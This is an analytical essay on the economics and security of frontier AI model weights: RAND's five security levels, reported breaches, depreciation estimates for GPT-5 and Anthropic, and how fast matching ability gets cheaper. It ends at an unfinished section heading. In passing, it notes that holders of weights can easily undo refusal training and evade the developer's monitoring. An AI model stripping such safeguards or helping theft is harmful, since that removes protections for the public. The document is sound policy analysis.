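# Do fast-aging AI models and open-weight rivals weaken the case for guarding model weights?

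## Model weights, theft and the argument in outline

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability at a given time.

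Security experts disagree about how heavily a company should guard the weights of a frontier model against theft. Strong protection costs a great deal and slows the company's own work. Models also age fast. Within months, a better model overtakes the original, the price of comparable ability drops, and open-weight models come close to matching it. Some people conclude that a set of weights soon loses most of its value, so a developer has little reason to pay for strong protection. Whether they are right depends on what a thief gains from the weights, how expensive and disruptive protection is, and whose losses one counts.

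### What a copy of the weights allows

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce an answer, a computer turns the tokens into numbers, runs these through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. Training, the process that sets the weights, takes much longer. Inference does not change the weights, so a copy on someone else's machines behaves like the original.

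*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explained why weights are so attractive to steal. Reproducing them without theft takes training data, algorithmic improvements and an enormous amount of computing. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the computing would have taken a single chip thousands of years and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it. The architecture, which is the plan of the model's layers, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

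*Securing AI Model Weights* also puts the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes, so a thief cannot run one on a laptop and has to own or rent powerful hardware. Using a model still takes far fewer resources than making one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This slightly overstates the thief's position, because the stolen copy falls behind from the day of the theft if the thief lacks the staff, data and methods that produce its successor.

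A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor what customers ask, block requests, shut accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. These controls run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a thief who runs a copy elsewhere. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is stored in the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it, but it gives weak protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that people who hold a model's weights can undo such training far more easily than customers of a closed service can get round it. Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to give stronger protection. By one result the report cites, it prevents retraining for harmful ends ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards,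 though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

Those findings come from open-weight models, but Bengio and colleagues extend them to stolen models and warn that these may have none of the mitigations. A developer can test and filter a model before a planned release, whereas a thief takes a model that nobody has prepared for release. The thief also faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that makes a company careful, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. Theft is less serious than public release in one respect, because a thief may keep the copy private, while a public release makes the model available to everyone.

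### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
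| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; people who try every target at random | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practicable |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tightly controlled access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
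| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run over 100 such operations a year | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives priority | Weights on a fully isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers |

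RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that one could only plausibly claim this of an SL5 system. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder one of the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed estimates. RAND also expressly did not say which level a given model needs, and the whole argument about ageing models depends on the answer.

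SL5 costs money and also restricts how developers operate. A commercial model has to be online at all hours, while SL5 calls for isolation, and RAND held that developers would need further research before they could serve customers at that level. SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose a critical fault. Some of the interviewed experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

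SL5 is also slow to reach. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a purpose-built facility for running trained models, not an upgrade to an existing one. Buildings and special hardware take years to plan and procure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on the original RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The think tank IFP, which published the proposal, lists work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, with the White House coordinating agencies over two to three years. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group, said in a talk published as *Security* that the group aims to make SL5 an option for US laboratories within three years.

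According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and without such a push AI systems will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches it. This assessment comes from people who campaign for SL5, but Bengio and colleagues also expect work on hardware supply chains and facilities to take years, although developers could make some other improvements fairly quickly. A company that starts on SL5 now would therefore be building it for models that do not yet exist.

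### The public record on theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

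Events in the autumn of 2026 make the statement harder to repeat without qualification. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators traced the earlier breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. On 9 November, the company confirmed that the earlier breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The Russian business outlet Инк, citing Fireworks, also lists model weights among the compromised data.

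So criminals have probably taken weights of some kind. It is unclear from the coverage whose they were or how good the models were. Fireworks is a host, not a frontier developer, and much of its business is running open-weight models, so the most likely loss is customers' adapted versions of models whose originals are free to download. As of mid-November 2026, no report has named a frontier developer's closed model among the stolen material. The claim therefore still holds for frontier models but is now doubtful for weights in general.

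Two other stories from the same months are easy to mistake for weight theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September US security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and the weights of the copied model never leave their owner. In *AI #192*, the commentator thezvi described how security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in outside software. He added that the important break-ins so far had done little damage because testers and well-meaning hackers were behind most of them.

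A lack of known thefts of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Theft leaves the original weights in place, so the victim may not notice. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Criminals who sell or post a stolen model eventually reveal the theft, but a state that runs one quietly does not. The lack of known thefts is equally consistent with few capable attackers thinking weights are worth stealing, as the argument from ageing would predict, and with states having already stolen them.

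### The argument in numbered premises

The case against heavy protection runs as follows.

1. A frontier model has a short earning life, because a successor or a rival soon overtakes it.
2. The cost of matching its level of ability falls, so a thief saves less and less by stealing it.
3. Open-weight models soon offer much the same ability to anyone who wants it.
4. So a theft costs the developer little.
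5. So strong security is not worth its price.

The first three premises are checkable claims about markets and technology, and they have respectable support. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, starts from the observation that a demonstrated capability becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware improves, algorithms grow more efficient and knowledge spreads. RAND's 2024 study accepts the extreme case of premise 3, that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The argument extends this point from the same model to one that is nearly as good, and how far it can be extended depends on how close the two models are.

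The two conclusions depend on assumptions that the list leaves out. A theft costs the developer little only if lost sales make up most of the damage, but a company might also lose its customers' trust, face lawsuits or give away methods that its next model shares. Premise 5 then follows only if the cost of security can be compared with the value of a single model. That comparison is wrong if the same guarded facility protects every model a company trains over five years.

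People also use the argument to support two different claims. The descriptive claim is that developers do reason this way and spend less on security because their models age. The normative claim is that they are right to do so. Evidence from budgets, internal decisions and published policies could settle the descriptive claim, but the normative one depends on whose losses count. Premise 4 covers only private loss, meaning the developer's own losses from a theft. None of the five steps includes external harm, which is the harm to everyone else. Without it, the argument can show at most that spending less on security serves a company's shareholders well.

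One can accept the descriptive claim and reject the normative one, as regulators of other dangerous industries have done. A RAND review of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that oversight bodies had set them up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For AI, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, calls for public money, among other things, to pay for security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories, so they have an interest in more spending. The paper's evidence also only partly supports the descriptive claim. It stresses that state attackers are more than any single company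 can handle, and a company could decide for that reason that SL5 is not worth the money, even if its models kept their value for decades.

The main objection to the normative claim is that a model's market value and its danger may fall at different speeds. Its market value depends on what rivals offer, while the harm it can do depends on how well its potential victims can defend themselves.

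## How new releases shorten a model's earning life

A model depreciates when better releases reduce what its weights can earn for their owner. The weights don't wear out, because running a model does not change them, but what customers will pay for it depends on how it compares with the best alternative on sale. A software firm that chose a coding model in March, for example, has a reason to switch if it finds a better one at the same price in June.

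AI customers can switch models more easily than a factory owner can replace machines. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). But engineers still have to test a new model on their own tasks and rewrite the instructions they tuned for the old one, so a better rival usually takes weeks or months to win customers.

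The effect on a developer's revenue depends heavily on whether the newer model is its own or a rival's. A customer who switches from OpenAI's GPT-5 to Google's Gemini stops paying OpenAI, while one who moves to GPT-5.2 keeps paying OpenAI. A model can therefore lose nearly all its users without its developer losing any.

### Time in the lead and time as flagship

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Models lose customers more slowly than this suggests, because a new leader may be ahead by a margin that few users would notice, and sometimes it comes from the same company as the old one.

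Tenure, the time a model spends as its developer's flagship, is closer to a commercial lifespan. The Epoch analysis *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts GPT-5's tenure at about four months, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. It counts GPT-5.1 as part of the same tenure and ends it at the release of GPT-5.2, which had more recent training data and reportedly a new architecture. Counting GPT-5.2 as another version of GPT-5 would make the tenure at least seven months.

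Competition helped end GPT-5's earning life. Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months, and GPT-5.2 reportedly came out of a "code red" that OpenAI declared in response to competitors. OpenAI chose when to replace GPT-5, but it had little freedom to wait.

### What OpenAI earned during GPT-5's tenure

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both suggested that each model earns back its development costs even though their companies lose money. This can happen when spending grows fast. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to develop a model that brings in $2 billion the next year, after running costs. The model has earned twice what it cost to develop, but if the company spends $3 billion on the successor that same year, it still reports a loss of $1 billion. If customers leave before the model has brought in $1 billion, it doesn't recover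 its development cost.

Sevilla and colleagues used press reports about OpenAI's finances to test the claim on GPT-5. The figures below are from their March 2026 revision, which raised the estimated cost of inference and lowered that of marketing.

| Item | Estimate | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | About $1.5 billion a month, from reported sales in July and December 2025 |
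| Inference compute | $4 billion | A share of OpenAI's inference bill for the year, in proportion to revenue |
| Gross profit | $2 billion | Revenue minus inference compute |
| Staff who run the products | $1 billion | 40% of pay and stock awards |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion | Spending in 2024, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |
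| Research and development (R&D) before launch | $5 billion | About 35% of an estimated $15 billion for 2025 |

Gross profit came to about 30% of revenue, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even, not counting R&D or the share of revenue it owed Microsoft, reportedly about 20%. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D in the four months before launch, and gross profit recovered about two fifths of that. At $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as flagship to recover all of it, but it had only four. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owner must extract its value before a competitor or a successor makes it obsolete.

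Both the revenue and R&D figures cover more than GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so the $6 billion is for everything it sold in those months, including GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and access for outside programmers. GPT-5 itself earned less than that. The R&D figure includes failed experiments and research that will benefit later models. Sevilla and colleagues chose to start counting in April 2025, after OpenAI released an earlier model called o3, so they left out older work on reasoning models that probably helped GPT-5. They describe the calculation as illustrative.

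The shortfall remains under some changes to these choices. Between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference spending went on people who use ChatGPT for free. Counting that spending as advertising instead of a running cost would raise gross profit to only about $4 billion, still less than the R&D. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the count to include GPT-5.2's first three months as the default model, gross profit reached about $4 billion and R&D at least $7 billion. They thought three more months might close the gap. That looks slightly optimistic, because making $3 billion would take more than four months at the $0.7 billion OpenAI made in February 2026.

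The accounts support the premise of a short earning life, but in a narrower sense than usual. OpenAI had less time to sell GPT-5 as its best product than it needed to pay for the research. Yet OpenAI's sales rose during that time, from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December. The figures do not track any monthly decline in the value of GPT-5's weights, so the case for one has to rest on theory.

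### An equation for falling behind

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a mathematical model of the AI industry in which the value of a company's AI depends on its capability relative to its rivals'. Customers choose a supplier by capability, price and personal taste. When prices are equal, each company's market share is proportional to its capability raised to the power θ, which measures how much customers care about capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5.

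Suppose four equally capable companies each start with 25% of the market. If one improves its model by 10%, its share rises to about 30% and the others fall to about 23% each. If three improve by 10%, the fourth falls to about 21%, even though its own model hasn't changed.

From this setup Zhang and Zhang derive a yearly rate of depreciation for company *i* at time *t*:

δᵢ(t) = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × max{0, Gapᵢ(t)}

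- δ₀ is ordinary wear on servers and the upkeep of code, which they set at 8% a year. Weights do not suffer from either, so a thief with a copy would have only the wear on the thief's own machines.
- g is the yearly growth of the technological frontier, set at 10%. The multiplier δ₁ turns this growth into lost value. It equals 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of competing companies, so value falls faster when customers care more about quality or have more suppliers to choose from.
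- Gapᵢ(t) measures how far the company trails the leader. It is the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the company's own, and the "max" sets it to zero for a company that trails nobody. The multiplier δ₂, set at 0.6, fixes how harshly the market punishes a laggard.

Strictly, the value that falls at this rate is a "shadow price", the amount by which the company's worth would rise if its AI became slightly more capable. The middle term of the equation, δ₁g, applies to every company, so even the one with the best model loses value each year unless it keeps improving. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

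They then simulated a market of four companies. At baseline, each company's AI lost about 23% of its value a year. In the fifth year, they raised one company's research investment by 50% and kept the others' unchanged. The rivals' annual loss rose above 40%, the shadow price of their AI approached zero within five years, and the company that invested more took almost the whole market. At the moment of the change, each 1% improvement in the leader's capability cut the value of its rivals' AI by 2.4%.

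The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. All the data come from a simulation whose settings Zhang and Zhang chose, though they write of verifying the effect "empirically". There is no market in used models, so no one can observe their prices. The 23% also conflicts with the paper's own settings. With four companies and a θ of 2.5, δ₁ is nearly 2.9, which they round to 2.8, and the baseline rate should then be about 36%. They get 23% by using a δ₁ of 1.5. In another run, the market leader stops all research, and they report both that its market share shrinks by 23% a year and that it falls from 25% to almost nothing in three years. Shrinking by 23% a year would leave the company with about half its original share after three years.

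Even the higher rates are slow compared with GPT-5's four months as the flagship. At 23% a year, a model's value halves in about three years, and at 40% it halves in under two. Over four months, GPT-5 would have lost about 7% of its value at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one. Part of the difference arises because a model stops being the flagship on a single day, while what it can earn may shrink gradually before and after. The assumed growth of the frontier may also be too low. For half the value to disappear in four months, with δ₁ at 2.8, the frontier would have to advance by about 70% a year. Capability in the simulation has no unit that can be matched to a real test, so nobody can say whether the assumed growth rate or 70% is closer to the truth.

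### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Anthropic has since provided better evidence in its S-1, published on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Taken alone, this figure suggests that a model's earning life is nearly over after six months, much sooner than in Zhang and Zhang's simulation.

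Some of that speed comes from growth. Anthropic's revenue was 3.6 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first, so a large share of it was new, and new customers tend to start with the newest model. Existing customers also switched to newer Claude models because those were better. The 80% is therefore not a measure of what an older Claude model would have earned without a successor. Anthropic would have kept some of the customers who switched and lost others to OpenAI and Google.

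The share that older models still earn is also large in dollars. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports, from an amended filing, that Anthropic took in $16.9 billion in the third quarter. If Azhar's share holds for that quarter, models more than six months old brought in up to $3.4 billion, almost 75% of what the whole company earned in 2025.

Developers keep selling overtaken models partly because customers have built products around them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages. An "active" model has full support, and a "legacy" model no longer receives updates. A "deprecated" model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a "retired" model fail. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude and set their own retirement schedules on some of their platforms, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it.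 A model's time as flagship is therefore the shortest reasonable measure of its earning life.

### What passes to the next model

Sevilla and colleagues give another reason not to treat GPT-5 as a simple loss. The research for GPT-5 probably informs its successors, and even an unprofitable model helps its developer attract customers and raise money for the next one. Charging all $5 billion to GPT-5 therefore overstates its cost.

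This is a good defence of OpenAI's finances, but it says less about the value of a particular set of weights, because what carries over is mostly know-how, data and code. A thief who copies only the weights gets little of these, and the developer keeps them even after the weights become worthless to both. However, developers often build several releases on the same base model, which is the result of the longest and most expensive stage of training. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 has a new base, which implies that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared one. A shared base model keeps earning money after the release that introduced it is retired, so its weights can stay useful for longer than that release lasts.

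### Company revenue while models aged

Anthropic's sales show that a company can grow quickly even when each of its models has a short earning life. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives an annual rate of about $68 billion. OpenAI's revenue was about $13.1 billion in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of $2.1 billion for February 2026 gives an annual rate of about $25 billion. The two annual rates are more than half a year apart, so they do not show which company was larger.

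Annual rates like these are calculated by assuming that one good month or quarter will repeat, which is a strong assumption when customers can leave at will. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Muppidi and Hirsch report. Nearly half of its revenue in the first six months came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic records those fees as a cost, so its revenue figures include them.

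Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, the headline figure in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), has little to do with ageing models. About $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of notes it had issued to investors. The first-half operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

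These figures allow a rough version of the GPT-5 exercise for Anthropic. Revenue plus the operating loss puts its costs for the half-year at $17 billion. According to a chart from R&D World, $9.7 billion of that was R&D, which leaves $7.2 billion for everything else. Subtracting that $7.2 billion from revenue leaves about $9 billion before R&D. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's total costs were about $9.3 billion, which included inference, sales staff and probably a $1.5 billion legal settlement as well as R&D. Its models thus appear to have earned more in six months than the company had spent on R&D in the previous six.

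This comparison is stricter than the one Sevilla and colleagues made, because it deducts every running cost, not only inference, and Anthropic still comes out ahead. The two calculations cover different periods and companies, and both mix several models together. Even so, Anthropic's models paid for themselves despite their short lives when revenue grew fast enough, so GPT-5's shortfall is not a rule for the industry.

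Investors also seem to value Anthropic for its future models and its ability to keep producing them. Some valued the company at about $1.5 trillion around the time of its IPO filing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. They would be unlikely to pay that much for the current models alone, since most will be out of favour within a year.

### When the pace changes

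Anthropic's growth also depends on keeping up with its rivals. Its revenue grew by about 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practical use. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus but were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, relative value affected the growth of a whole company. The evidence is thin, though, because Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is approaching saturation. Revenue also kept rising throughout the weaker period, so Anthropic kept its existing business even as its growth slowed.

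A company in this position cannot easily stop developing new models and rely on revenue from its current one. Cabot Wealth reports that Anthropic has signed commitments worth $895 billion through 2045, mostly for computing, with nearly half due by the end of 2030. Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing, which requires new models. The pressure would ease if every developer slowed down together, because current models would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back their costs.

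Anthropic may already be slowing down. It has moved the training of its next flagship from November 2026 to January 2027, according to a brief, second-hand Russian-language report, The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. One stated reason is to protect the weights better against theft. Under Zhang and Zhang's equation, the effect of such a delay depends on whether rivals also wait. If Anthropic waits alone, its current model stays the flagship for longer while the gap to its rivals widens, so the model loses value faster. If OpenAI and Google wait as well, the frontier advances more slowly and every existing model keeps its value for longer, which also makes its weights worth more to a thief.

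## Falling prices and what a thief saves

The second premise of the argument is that matching a frontier model keeps getting cheaper, so a thief saves less and less by stealing one. Most published estimates do have AI getting cheaper, but they put the yearly fall anywhere from 7% to a factor of 900. Part of the disagreement arises because people quote three different quantities as if they were one:

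- The token price at a fixed ability is what a customer pays per million tokens for a model that reaches a given test score.
- The price per completed task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs to finish the job. It can rise while the token price falls.
- The cost of training an equal model is what a developer would have to spend to reach the same ability from scratch.

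A thief skips training, so the cost of training an equal model is the closest measure of what a theft saves. The price of using a model matters less directly. A thief who wants a capable model for ordinary work could pay for access instead, and has less reason to steal as the price falls. A thief who plans to sell access also has to compete at that price.

### Token prices and task prices

The steepest estimated declines are in token prices. Epoch AI set milestones such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each one. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of the science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4 answered 53% correctly and cost $0.12, about 300 times less. GPT-4's score was an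 easy milestone to pass, because guessing gets about 25% right. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest drops came in the last year of its data and might not continue.

Token prices became a worse guide to the cost of work once developers released reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because customers pay for those tokens too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of completing whole tests. They multiplied the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They estimated that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figures partly to counting the tokens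 used and partly to their later starting date and larger set of models.

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), a newer Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, also counts tokens but finds a faster fall. It estimates that the cost of a given score has dropped 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For example, a score of 81% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

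Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, they were falling by 32% a quarter. Over a full year, the first rate would cut prices 75-fold and the second fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across ability levels, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* concludes that even an advanced model may give its developer only a brief advantage, though Anthropic's growth suggests that a company can do well from a series of brief advantages.

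Both studies follow customers who always pick the cheapest adequate model, which few real customers do. Both also rely on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead covers the whole market. It estimates how posted token prices vary with a model's ability, and how the price of a given ability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable measures of ability gave central estimates between 29% and 59%. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

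The switch from the cheapest models to the whole market does not explain all of the difference. Among the more capable models in Zhu's data, even the lowest token prices fell by only 37% to 57% a year. Several models had already reached those capability levels by January 2025, so the steep early fall in prices may have been over.

Zhu's first version, from August 2026, also included a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew it in November. He had taken his token counts from a single measurement that summer and applied them to all the earlier months, and the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

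Prices have fallen much less for customers who always want the best model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved in about 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.6 years for the middle class. Flagship prices had almost no trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. A developer can thus charge a high price for each new flagship even as the price of a model as capable as its last one falls sharply.

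### The cost of running an old copy

A thief cannot take advantage of most of these price falls, because they come from new models. Zhu attributes the whole decline in his index to the rising ability of the models on sale. The prices of models already on the market fell by only about 7% a year. The cost of running an old stolen copy falls only as chips and software improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), better hardware increases computing per dollar about 1.3-fold a year.

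If a thief had stolen the OpenAI model that cost customers $0.30 a question and could run it for a tenth of that, each answer would still cost 75 times as much as one of the same quality from GPT-5.6 Luna. For ordinary work, the thief would soon be better off paying to use Luna.

This strongly supports the second premise, but only for thieves who could use a paid account instead. People who want to avoid a paid service's monitoring have to steal a model, find an open-weight one that is good enough, or train their own, and the cost of training matters more to them than the price of tokens.

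### How fast training gets cheaper

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Hardware also improves 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of training to that ability falls about fourfold a year.

Recent estimates are higher and much less certain. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and different colleagues looked for models that had matched an earlier frontier model with less training. The amount of training needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They had few models to compare and call the method "quite unreliable".

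*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates how fast the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability is falling. For each level, its author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least training computing so far. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. He expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

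These studies measure different things. The threefold estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, while MIRI's also covers the later stages. Both recent studies measure how cheaply followers catch up. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Newer models also tend to reason for longer before answering, which can raise a score without extra training, but whoever runs the model pays more for each answer.

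Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and concluded that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Most of the fall may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the computing needed falls fastest for developers who have that data, and an outsider with money and chips but poor data would still save a great deal by stealing weights.

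Estimates of running costs sometimes get mixed into this discussion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures together: a halving of the computing needed for training every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year, and threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. The last figure is about running models, not training them. Gundlach and colleagues took the price trend for open-weight models and removed the effect of better hardware. Many companies can host these models, so none can charge far above cost. The figure's closeness to the training estimates may be a coincidence.

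### A model that cost $1 billion to train

If the cost of training an equal model falls by a factor of r each year, then after t months it equals the original cost divided by r^(t/12). For a model that cost $1 billion, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Yearly fall | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 693 | 577 | 333 |
| 4-fold | 630 | 500 | 250 |
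| 6-fold | 550 | 408 | 167 |
| 10-fold | 464 | 316 | 100 |
| 20-fold | 368 | 224 | 50 |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model equal to a $1 billion flagship would still cost $630 million to build after four months. A thief can therefore still save money long after a successor replaces the stolen model. The assumed rate matters more as time passes. After a year, a thief would save $333 million at the lowest rate in the table and $50 million at the highest.

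The table covers only the computing for a successful training run, and most of what it leaves out makes theft more attractive. A rival also has to hire researchers and engineers, gather data and pay for failed runs. Such costs make up part of the estimated $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D before GPT-5's launch. A less experienced outsider might have more failed runs. Training also takes months, while a stolen copy works as soon as the thief has the hardware to run it.

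The formula also assumes that anyone with enough money can get the chips and knows how to use them. Shortly after a new model appears, its developer may be the only company able to make one like it at any price. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips may value a stolen model at far more than the dollar saving.

Distillation, by contrast, may reduce what a thief saves, because it may give a rival much of a closed model's ability for less than the table suggests. The thief's expenses, from the break-in to the machines that run the copy, also reduce the saving.

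### Ord's argument from long answers

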